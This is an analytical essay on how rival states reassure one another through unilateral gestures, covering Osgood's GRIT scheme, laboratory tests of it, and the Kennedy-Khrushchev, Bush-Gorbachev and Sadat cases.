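A public promise can constrain a state abroad as well as at home if other countries stop believing states that break their word. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested for this loss of trust among 1,515 American adults. They read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All of them then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

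For China, learning of the earlier commitment lowered the average answer by 0.40 points and the share who would probably believe it by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 points, a drop small enough to be chance. Respondents read about a build-up whether or not they were told of the commitment, so these differences come from the broken promise. A rival therefore seems to risk more of its reputation than an ally does when it makes a promise.

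But the penalty was narrow. Respondents who knew of the broken promise were not significantly less willing to work with either government, and on four other measures Takei found no sign that China suffered more than Japan. He measured reactions after a promise had been broken, so his study doesn't show whether the prospect of a penalty makes people believe the promise in the first place. The evidence on audience costs at home is mixed too. In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but in 2023 Takei and Phil Paolino could not reproduce the result.

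In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) studied a related kind of promise, in which a state making a threat says it will leave its target alone if the target complies. They argue that greater strength makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. In their survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, a record of broken promises lowered belief in China's assurances by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Takei points out that the version of China with the bad record had also behaved more aggressively in the past, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the broken promises.

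### From students to leaders

None of these experiments included foreign ministers. Yoder and Haynes argue that this affects the size of their results more than the direction. If leaders are more rational than undergraduates, they should follow Kydd's logic at least as closely, and the shortfall in cooperation may be smaller among them.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between leaders and everyone else is modest. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars overstate the difference. In a 2018 study, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon asked members of Israel's parliament to judge costly signals. Both sunk costs and tied hands persuaded them, but how much depended on each politician's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or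 political experience. A career in government does not seem to stop people from interpreting signals according to what they already believe. However, the Israeli study was about resolve, and its results may not carry over to reassurance, for the reasons Yoder gives.

Leaders also decide with advisers, but this may not correct their biases. In three large experiments, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, including reactive devaluation. A 2025 study by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups changed their estimates of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did after receiving new information. If the same is true of peaceful signals, a cabinet would be harder to reassure than any of its members alone.

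A gesture may be more likely to change people's minds when they have time to think. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive judgement favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American officials during the Cold War. On that evidence, a gesture would be more likely to work in a quiet month than in a crisis.

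Surveys of the public are weak evidence of how intelligence services react to a rival's gesture. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) uses archives to study British judgements of Nazi Germany and American judgements of the Soviet Union in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Political leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. Intelligence organisations paid most attention to the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. A warm summit might therefore change a president's mind without changing the analysts', while the analysts would notice the withdrawal of several tank divisions even if it made little impression on the president.

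## How does Osgood's scheme work, and does it?

Osgood, who taught at the University of Illinois, designed GRIT for rivals who expect tricks from each other. He named it in the title of a 1960 report, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, and set out the full scheme in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He started from the observation that each side in an arms race already reciprocates the other's moves. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that this habit offered some hope, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). Governments that respond so readily to threats might also respond to friendly steps. His small example came from earlier that year, when the Soviet Union released the crew of an American reconnaissance plane, Kennedy repeated that American U-2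 spy flights were over, and editorials markedly changed how they portrayed both countries.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Suppose a government decides to close one of its overseas bases, a step Osgood suggested. Under his rules, it first announces the closure publicly and explains that it is one of a series of steps meant to reduce tension. If the government didn't explain the move, the rival would supply its own explanation, as Dulles did with the Soviet troop cuts of 1956. Because the announcement is public, backing out would also damage the government's reputation.

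The government then closes the base on the date it gave, even if the rival has promised nothing. Waiting for a promise would turn the step into an offer in a negotiation, and missing the date would give the rival good reason to ignore the next announcement. The government invites the rival to respond but does not demand a particular response, because a leader who gives in to a demand looks weak at home and the rival knows best which concessions it can safely make.

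Osgood also wanted steps that the rival could check for itself. Foreign observers can see whether a base is empty, but they would have to trust a promise to slow down secret research.

The next step should come in a different field or a different part of the world, perhaps a scientific exchange or a trade concession. Several military concessions in one region would weaken the state's position there, and the rival might conclude that pressure was working. Osgood also writes, in rules quoted from his book by Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), that the rival should not be able to predict a step before the state announces it. A suspicious government can explain away one friendly act more easily than a long series of them, and Osgood says the series must go on for a considerable time, whatever the immediate response and whatever trouble breaks out elsewhere.

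The remaining rules protect the state that goes first. It keeps its ability to retaliate, including with nuclear weapons, and takes no step that would cripple its other defences. Osgood thought a secure deterrent was what allowed a country to run small risks for peace. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from 1965, distinguishes this policy from unilateral disarmament partly because no step may be so large that reciprocity becomes impossible. If the rival reciprocates, the state risks more in its next step. Otherwise, the steps stay small. If the rival takes advantage of a step, the state resists firmly enough to undo the gain and then resumes the series.

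The nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had ten criteria for the scheme, and that they put much more emphasis than before on protecting the state from a rival that fails to cooperate.

The weakest of Osgood's 1962 rules is that the state must be sincere. He required this because he thought both allies and enemies would soon notice insincerity. But an expansionist state can follow every other rule for a while, and an observer cannot directly check whether it is sincere.

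### Tit for tat, treaties and the single large step

*Tit for tat* is the best-known strategy for games that the same players repeat. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Such a player is hard to exploit more than once, and the strategy won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. But if two states are already arming and each copies the other's last move, both will keep arming forever. Under GRIT, one of them makes a friendly move anyway and continues to make them for some time even if the other doesn't reciprocate, which gives an exploitative rival more chances to take advantage.

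Negotiation can stall for a similar reason. Neither side gives anything up until both agree on a fair exchange, so each waits for the other to concede. Osgood wrote that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and the two taking turns to lead. GRIT is less precise than a treaty. No text records what each side owes the other, and neither has a right to inspect. Osgood thought GRIT might help stalled talks move forward, and didn't see it as a substitute for treaties.

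A separating step of the right size, as Kydd describes, shows at once whether a state is security-seeking or expansionist, whereas a small step is only weak evidence. Suppose a security-seeking state is one and a half times as likely as an expansionist one to take each small step. An observer's trust, starting at 0.1, would rise to only 0.14 after the first step but would pass 0.5 after the sixth.

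That calculation gives repeated steps too much weight by treating each one as independent evidence. A state that faked the first step will probably fake a second one of the same size. GRIT therefore depends on making the steps larger, because eventually one should require a greater sacrifice than a pretender is willing to make.

But the danger to the honest state also grows. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who behaved well over small matters will still do so when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. The same danger arises in Kydd's model when the first round matters little. A state following Osgood's rules can limit its losses at each stage, but it can't know in advance at which stage a partner who was only pretending to cooperate will cheat.

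### Lindskold's experiments

The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold spent years testing GRIT in the laboratory, usually with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 1978 study, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds, in three blocks of ten, against an opponent that followed one of four set strategies. In the GRIT strategy, the opponent announced that it meant to cooperate and then did so. Another strategy involved no verbal communication, and in a third, the control, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time and announced nothing.

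Both groups and individuals cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with any of the others. The result for groups is useful because governments decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals and sometimes less cooperative. But the difference between the four strategies disappeared towards the end of the last block. Announcements seem to have led players to cooperate sooner, while a long enough run of friendly behaviour worked as well without them. The samples were small. If Lindskold divided the players evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy.

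In another experiment, 96 people, half of them women, played against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either carried on as before or switched to GRIT, which in this version included some retaliation. Lindskold also varied whether participants chose before the opponent, at the same time or afterwards. Those who chose afterwards could very easily exploit the opponent's cooperation. GRIT produced more cooperation in all three arrangements. This is good evidence that people don't automatically take advantage of a conciliatory opponent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the announcements, because the GRIT opponent both talked more and behaved differently.

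The choice of game limits what these experiments can show about reassurance. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every player has the preferences of an expansionist state, and players cooperate because they expect to meet the same opponent again. Lindskold therefore showed that GRIT can make cooperation look worthwhile even to people with a reason to cheat, but not that it helps an observer tell a peaceful opponent from one who cooperates now in order to cheat later. Yoder and Haynes tested that with Kydd's game. Lindskold's simulated opponents also all finished by cooperating, so none of them turned out to be cheats.

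### Kennedy and Khrushchev, June to November 1963

The best-known real case began less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, with a speech by President Kennedy at American University in Washington.

| Date in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy halts American nuclear tests in the atmosphere for as long as other countries hold back too |
| 15 June | Khrushchev welcomes the speech and announces a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
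| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a "hotline" for emergency messages |
| 2 July | Khrushchev says he will accept a test ban that leaves out underground tests |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow |
| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint expedition to the Moon |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union |
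| 17 October | Both countries support a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit |
| 22 November | An assassin kills Kennedy |

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months the "Kennedy experiment" and argued that they supported the psychology behind GRIT. The sequence resembles Osgood's scheme. Kennedy announced a step in public and carried it out without waiting for a Soviet promise, and the Soviets responded in a different field within five days. The steps that followed covered weapons, communications, space and trade.

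These steps also required little sacrifice. Etzioni himself pointed out that the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and would need a year or two to study the results, and that the Soviet bombers were probably being phased out already. By Kydd's standard, an expansionist state could have taken most of these steps as easily as a peaceful one. They did change the mood, which soon began to worry people in Washington.

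Etzioni, in an account reproduced in Clinton St. Quarterly, says the thaw stalled because it worked too well. Moscow began to offer its own initiatives, so the administration had to respond or be blamed for spoiling the new spirit, and it feared losing control of the process. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and a presidential election was a year away. American officials had carried out the first half of Osgood's scheme, but they did not want to take the larger steps it called for next.

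Some of the exchanges continued after Kennedy's death. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn lists matching reductions in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops at the front in Central Europe. He says Etzioni missed the steps taken under President Johnson.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood, but the thaw was probably an improvisation that happened to resemble GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, who as Kennedy's national security adviser was in a position to know about any plan, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found two entries for it in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one of them for a copy that a man in Ann Arbor had sent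 in, but these are poor evidence that Kennedy read it.

The Soviet response also has other possible explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and they might have sought calmer relations whoever spoke first. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which gave him a reason to settle with the West. The test ban treaty, the main result of the thaw, was also not purely a reply to Kennedy's speech. Britain and the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in 1962, and Khrushchev had agreed to new talks in Moscow before Kennedy announced them in the speech, along with the testing halt.

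These facts mean the speech deserves less credit, but it still deserves some. The Soviet press printed it in full, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Most likely, both leaders already wanted an agreement, and Kennedy's gesture made it easier for Khrushchev to defend one. The case is therefore much better evidence that GRIT can help rivals who already want an agreement than that it can win over a rival who does not want to improve relations.

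### Bush and Gorbachev, September and October 1991

The second case involved far more weapons, most of them *tactical* nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms, such as artillery shells, for use on or near a battlefield. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that American officials were unsure who had controlled the Soviet arsenal during it. They also feared that weapons would fall into the wrong hands if the Soviet Union broke up.

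In early September President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new disarmament proposals. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney offered to remove nuclear weapons from ships and submarines, but Bush wanted a plan that covered every kind of tactical weapon, and Cheney brought him one on 16 September, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*.

Bush announced the plan on television on 27 September. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He suggested specific steps Gorbachev might take in return. Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, and to take bombers and 503 long-range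 missiles off alert. He went further than Bush by halting nuclear tests for a year and promising to cut 1,000 more long-range warheads than the new START treaty required. In January 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced more cuts on successive days.

Corin cites the researcher Joshua Handler's estimates of the results. American tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991, and Russia had 3,590 in 2001. The Russian side gave up at least 11,400 weapons and the American side about 5,500. Negotiators might have argued for years about such an unequal exchange, and the START treaty had taken them most of a decade. With parallel pledges, each side could abolish whole categories of weapon without first agreeing on how many the other had.

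Bidgood counts this as GRIT, but Bush ignored two of Osgood's rules. His first step was enormous, and the pledges came with no inspections or exchange of data. According to Corin, the lack of reliable information later led to repeated suspicion and occasional accusations of cheating. Bush had promised to eliminate all the warheads for the Lance missile, supposedly 850, yet by 1997 the United States had dismantled 1,170. No public source gave a precise count of the Soviet weapons at the start.

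Sceptics say the cuts would have happened anyway. The American Joint Staff had already concluded that nuclear artillery was expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete, and Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have scrapped its own weapons as they became obsolete. This argument better explains why the cuts required little sacrifice than why they happened so quickly. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff had strongly opposed giving up nuclear artillery, and Bush's cuts went deeper than those the Joint Chiefs had recommended.

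The coup better explains the timing. Both governments were afraid of losing control of the same weapons, so each had a reason to lock them up whatever it thought of the other. Bush's advisers also told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to be seen leading disarmament rather than following it. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, notes that he took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Gorbachev had also announced large unilateral troop cuts in 1988, so Bush was arguably the one reciprocating.

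By 1991, Washington had little doubt about Gorbachev's intentions, so that year's exchange is good evidence that announced, unilateral steps can bring large, rapid cuts when two governments already want similar things. It provides little evidence about whether such steps can create trust between enemies.

### Forty years of moves and replies

Two famous successes are a small and flattering sample. The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman instead examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over several decades. Researchers in this field score each recorded event, from a treaty to a border clash, by how friendly or hostile it was, and then look for patterns in the scores. In simplified form, American behaviour towards the Soviet Union in one period might follow the equation

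*U*(now) = *b* × *U*(before) + *c* × *S*(before)

where *U* is how friendly the United States was to the Soviet Union and *S* how friendly the Soviet Union was in return. A large *b* means that American policy mostly follows its own routine, while a positive *c* means that it reciprocates.

Scholars had disagreed about which of the two drives great powers. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found that all three countries' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of both. The finding supports Osgood's assumption that governments answer friendly acts as well as hostile ones, and gives a reason for his rule about persistence. In an invented example where *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2 for both countries, one country makes a single gesture worth 10 points and then returns to its usual habits. The other's response peaks at 2.4 points and then fades. If the first country instead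 keeps its behaviour at 10, the response climbs towards 5.

In practice, as Goldstein and Freeman describe in *Three Way Street*, relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China improved between 1948 and 1989 by two steps forward and one step back. A government that abandoned its initiatives at the first setback would have given up too early.

Reciprocity in the scores does not establish trust. A state may return a concession because it now thinks better of its rival, or only because it hopes for another concession, and the equation is the same in either case. States also reciprocate hostile acts.

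The three relationships also affected one another unequally. Osgood wrote his rules for two rivals, but in the summer of 1963 Soviet officials hosted a Chinese delegation in Moscow during the same weeks as the test ban talks. The talks with the Chinese failed, and Beijing denounced the test ban treaty as a fraud.

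## Did Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 convince the West?

In 1988 many American officials suspected that Gorbachev's talk of peace was a trick, though Washington had little doubt about his intentions by the time of the 1991 nuclear cuts. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men, whatever the West did. The speech impressed many Western observers at once, but President George H. W. Bush took another year to be convinced, and by then the Berlin Wall had fallen. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd used Gorbachev's policy as the historical case for his model.

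### What Gorbachev promised

The official text of the speech, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces, contains these figures:

| Where | Promised cut |
|---|---|
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 men within two years |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | Six tank divisions withdrawn and disbanded by 1991; 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks in all |
| Allied countries and the European part of the Soviet Union together | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft |
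| Soviet Asia and Mongolia | "Considerable" reductions, with no figure |

Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units from the three allied countries. In the translation published as *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988), he said the divisions that stayed would become "unambiguously defensive" after losing many of their tanks. Some later accounts give larger figures for the troops leaving Eastern Europe. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) puts the number at 240,000, nearly five times the figure in the speech.

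Gorbachev also said in the speech that freedom of choice was a universal principle with no exceptions. Listeners took this to mean he was giving up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to send troops into allied countries to keep them communist.

### Why the tanks mattered more than the total

Gorbachev was cutting roughly a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, which had about 5.1 million members. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, an early reaction from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Moscow might reach its total by sending home construction brigades, and that it was already short of young recruits. An expansionist state could have made a cut like that without giving up much.

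NATO feared a sudden armoured attack out of East Germany. To launch one, Soviet commanders needed tanks to break through the front, special units to get them across rivers, and enough of both near the border to strike before NATO could bring up reinforcements. An army that only means to hold its ground has much less use for assault-crossing units.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* reported in January 1989 that the Soviet Union had 14 tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Removing six would cut its tank divisions there by more than 40 per cent, while removing 50,000 men would cut its troops by only about 10 per cent. A Soviet government that later decided to attack would first have to move replacements forward, which would give NATO time to notice. According to Bowen, American intelligence analysts similarly concluded in September 1989 that the cuts left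 the Soviet bloc able to attack but lengthened the time it would need to prepare.

An earlier Soviet cut shows that size alone could do little to reassure the West. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men, more than twice Gorbachev's figure, against strong opposition from his own officers. President Eisenhower's advisers accepted the numbers and understood that Khrushchev was taking a political risk, but they did not change their view of Soviet aims, because he was replacing the men with nuclear missiles and his army remained in East Germany.

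### Surprise in Washington

American intelligence had not predicted cuts on this scale. In a top-secret estimate two weeks before the speech, the intelligence agencies judged that Moscow would rather negotiate mutual reductions with NATO, which might take years, though it could withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect. Savranskaya and Blanton (2008) published the estimate in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*.

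Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He had just dismissed talk of very large cuts as unfounded when the news arrived. He told the senators that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, people would have called the prediction crazy. His office had struggled to get a hearing even for predictions of 50,000 or 60,000.

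By Kydd's reasoning, a cut that officials had thought impossible should have changed their opinion a great deal. Some people did respond this way, including General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, who called the announcement the most significant step since the alliance's founding. President Reagan was more careful. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to cut Armed Forces by 500,000 men* reported him as saying that history would regard the cuts as important if Gorbachev made them "speedily and in full". But Reagan had largely made up his mind already. In Moscow that May, he had said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

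Gorbachev most needed to persuade Bush, who had just won the presidential election. He met Bush and Reagan on Governors Island in New York harbour straight after the speech. Their private meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the American record reproduced in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1988). Bush said he wanted to build on Reagan's work but would need a little time to review the issues.

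### Bush's year of review

The review took months. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, argued in January 1989 that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance and had found a "peace offensive" more useful than bluster. He later wrote that an early summit would have created euphoria that weakened Western resolve. In May, Bush said at Texas A&M University that Moscow could not simply declare a new relationship and would have to earn it.

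The intelligence agencies disagreed. In an April 1989 estimate, some analysts described Gorbachev's policies as mainly tactical, meant to gain time for the Soviet economy to recover, while others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests. By October the agencies had found that the withdrawals matched Gorbachev's promise and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. They added that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense, so there was still room for suspicion even if Gorbachev kept his promise in full.

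To explain the delay, Bowen argues that officials believe a reassuring signal when the leader who sends it visibly risks his own position, for instance by defying his generals. Gorbachev did this, and the Americans noticed, but the risk also made them wonder how long he would last. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Gorbachev was sincere, gave him only an even chance of staying in power, and expected any successor to be hostile. That official's trust in the Soviet Union would be 45 per cent, below the one-half threshold in Kydd's game. A step that is hard to undo helps with this problem because it would also hamper a hostile successor. In his policy directive of September 1989, Bush called for changes in Soviet forces that Moscow could reverse only at great cost.

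Bowen concludes that Bush's team read the signal correctly from the start and doubted only what lay behind Gorbachev. This explains the worry about a coup better than it explains Scowcroft's complaint in January, which was about Gorbachev's own motives.

Western Europe responded sooner, which alarmed some officials there. Italian leaders complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that they would struggle to maintain defence spending as the public felt less threatened, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2018). Eisenstein (1989), at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned in *Arms control and disarmament* that the cuts might lead to calls for removing nuclear weapons from Europe. Governments that feared losing public support for defence had a reason to play down Gorbachev's gesture, even if it was sincere.

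Evangelista writes in *Explaining the Cold War's end* that Bush came to believe the Cold War was over only when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. Gorbachev told him there that the Soviet Union no longer considered the United States an enemy. That was cheap talk, but a year of events had made it plausible. A few members of Bush's administration were not convinced until 1990, when Moscow accepted a reunited Germany and cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

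### Which step told the West most?

The troop cuts were one of four large Soviet steps in about two years. Gorbachev had also unilaterally halted nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987. The table applies Kydd's test to each of the four steps.

| Step | Why an expansionist state might refuse | Why it might agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, signed December 1987 | It gives up the SS-20 missiles that threaten Western Europe | The United States gives up its missiles too, and the Soviet army keeps its advantage |
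| Troop cuts, announced December 1988 | It can no longer attack at such short notice | It can modernise the remaining units and send others back |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, complete by February 1989 | It abandons a country it has fought to control | It is not winning the war |
| Acceptance of change in Eastern Europe, 1989 | It loses its allies and the ground from which it could attack | It may find repression too expensive |

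The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Western critics thought it helped the Soviet Union, because the American missiles had been in Europe partly to offset the larger Soviet army. Gorbachev's troop cuts met this objection directly by shrinking that army, so they were better evidence of Soviet intentions than the treaty was.

Gorbachev's restraint in Eastern Europe was even better evidence that the Soviet Union was not expansionist. When communist governments began to fall in 1989, he had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the region and did not use them. An expansionist state would have had its strongest reason to act then, and his successors could not easily have regained the control he gave up. He had settled on this policy well before the crisis. Evangelista reports that Gorbachev warned East European leaders in November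 1986 that Soviet troops would no longer keep them in power.

But the effects of the troop cuts are hard to separate from those of the events of 1989. Gorbachev's promise of free choice was easier to believe because he was also withdrawing tanks. Evangelista thinks the speech helped to start the rejection of communist rule. If so, the cuts may have convinced Bush more through their effect on Poles, Hungarians and East Germans than through their effect on the military balance.

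### Money, pressure or personal contact

Many people think Gorbachev made the cuts because he ran out of money, and he certainly worried about it. On 3 November 1988 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country spent over twice as much on its military as the United States did. He wanted to hide the full figures from the public because he thought they would discredit his foreign policy. If poverty forced the cuts, they are weak evidence about Soviet aims, since a poor expansionist state would have had to make them too.

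But poverty does not explain why Gorbachev made the cuts alone. In the summer of 1988, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet leaders still meant to cut 500,000 men as part of a mutual reduction in Europe. Gorbachev decided to go first in late October. The economy had not changed much in those few months, but he had failed to get a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons from Reagan and was about to face a new president. He told the Politburo afterwards that the cuts had silenced people who complained that "not a single tank is withdrawn", according to minutes at the National Security Archive (1988). He had an economic reason to want a smaller army, but he also wanted to be believed, which was a reason not to wait for NATO.

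A second explanation is Western strength, which accounts fairly well for the INF Treaty. Brookings (2016) argues that the treaty depended on NATO's willingness to deploy American missiles in five European countries despite large protest movements. Western strength accounts less well for the troop cuts, which Bowen, citing Alan Collins, puts at 20 per cent more than the highest Western demand in the long-running talks on forces in Europe. A government giving in to pressure would normally stop at what the other side had asked for. Snyder (1988) also found that, before the speech, Gorbachev and his aides already held a theory of reassurance: they thought Soviet self-restraint and concessions could defuse American hostility.

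Personal contact is the hardest of the three to assess. Reagan and Gorbachev met five times, and the National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017) credits the summits with dramatically lowering both sides' sense of threat. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) similarly describes the end of the Cold War as a growth of trust that changes in power cannot fully explain. However, Gorbachev's meeting with Bush in December 1988 achieved nothing visible, while their meeting at Malta in December 1989 achieved a great deal. The main difference was what Gorbachev had done in the meantime. The conversation at Malta most likely helped Bush interpret those actions and would have achieved much less without them.

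### Was it GRIT?

Alan Collins argued in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) that Gorbachev's policy resembled Osgood's scheme and helped to end the rivalry. Richard Bitzinger had been more sceptical in RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*. He asked whether arms control had succeeded because of the unilateral steps or in spite of them, and noted the lack of a Western response.

In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph objected to Collins that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. He also thought the Americans had few doubts about Gorbachev's goals but held back because they doubted his ability to carry out his plans. Collins answered in *Reply* (1999) that Americans remained suspicious of Gorbachev's goals for longer than Ralph allowed. In his view, the Reagan administration accepted Soviet concessions without making its own because it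 believed its toughness had produced them. West Germany responded more warmly, partly because its experts had been meeting Soviet ones for years. Collins conceded that Gorbachev may have been using GRIT without knowing it.

Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's advice. He announced the cuts in public, gave dates, kept to them without a Western promise, and took steps in other fields. He also kept his nuclear deterrent. Osgood wanted each larger step to depend on the rival's response to the last one, but Gorbachev took larger steps while Washington was still reviewing its policy. Collins is therefore mostly right about how Gorbachev behaved, and Bitzinger is right that reciprocity was largely missing. The episode looks more like a series of Kydd's separating steps than the reciprocal process Osgood proposed.

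The West might have responded sooner if Gorbachev had raised the cuts privately first. Bidgood and Revill (2026) compared three other unilateral initiatives in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, and they advise governments to discuss such steps privately with the rival beforehand, so that it is less likely to dismiss them as propaganda. They also recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse. Osgood, by contrast, had wanted each step to come as a surprise. Gorbachev's announcement did surprise the West, and Scowcroft dismissed the speech as largely rhetoric.

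### What the Soviet Union and Gorbachev lost

The Soviet Union gave up the forward position in Europe that it had held since 1945. NATO made no matching cut, and a treaty limiting both sides' conventional forces followed only in November 1990. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's alliance in Eastern Europe, dissolved in July 1991. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union as it withdrew, so the danger that offensive realists stress most did not occur.

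The damage from the cuts came from inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had kept their size from most of the Politburo, and some military and KGB leaders learned the full scale only when he announced them. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had urged him to prepare housing for the officers who would lose their posts. Gorbachev never fully took that advice, and Savranskaya and Blanton link the officers' anger to the attempted coup of August 1991. The plotters had other grievances, above all the transfer of power from Moscow to the Soviet republics. Gorbachev survived the coup but lost his office that December, when the Soviet Union broke up.

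Bush's advisers had been right that hardliners might try to remove Gorbachev, but Savranskaya and Blanton think the advisers' caution wasted at least a year in which the two countries could have made deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The agreement on long-range weapons that Gorbachev had wanted in 1988 did not come until July 1991, three weeks before the coup.

Russians also remembered how little they had received in return. Alexei Arbatov wrote in 1993 that the West had quickly learned to take Russian concessions for granted. Collins believes this sense of betrayal helped extreme politicians in Moscow and pushed moderate ones to oppose NATO's expansion and delay the next nuclear treaty, START II.

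## Why did Sadat's visit to Jerusalem change Israeli minds?

Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, changed Israeli opinion in less than two weeks in November 1977 without withdrawing any soldiers. Gorbachev, by contrast, promised to withdraw thousands of tanks and still waited a year for Bush to believe him. Sadat had gone to war with Israel only four years earlier to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Lebow and Stein, in *Preventing War in the Middle East*, call his visit to Jerusalem the most striking example of effective reassurance.

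### From the offer to the treaty

On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go to the ends of the earth for peace, even to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Few people took him seriously. Shoufani (1978) followed the Israeli press day by day in *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative* and found high officials joking about the offer. An editorial in the newspaper Haaretz likened a visit to the coming of the Messiah, but warned that Sadat might only want Washington to pressure Israel.

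Prime Minister Menachem Begin replied on 10 November that Israel would receive Sadat with the honours due to a president. He broadcast an appeal to the Egyptian people the next day and wrote a formal invitation on 15 November, according to the documents listed in Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017). The same day, a newspaper printed an interview in which Mordechai Gur, the Israeli chief of staff, suggested that the visit might be a cover for military preparations. The defence minister reprimanded Gur. Sadat landed in Israel on 19 November.

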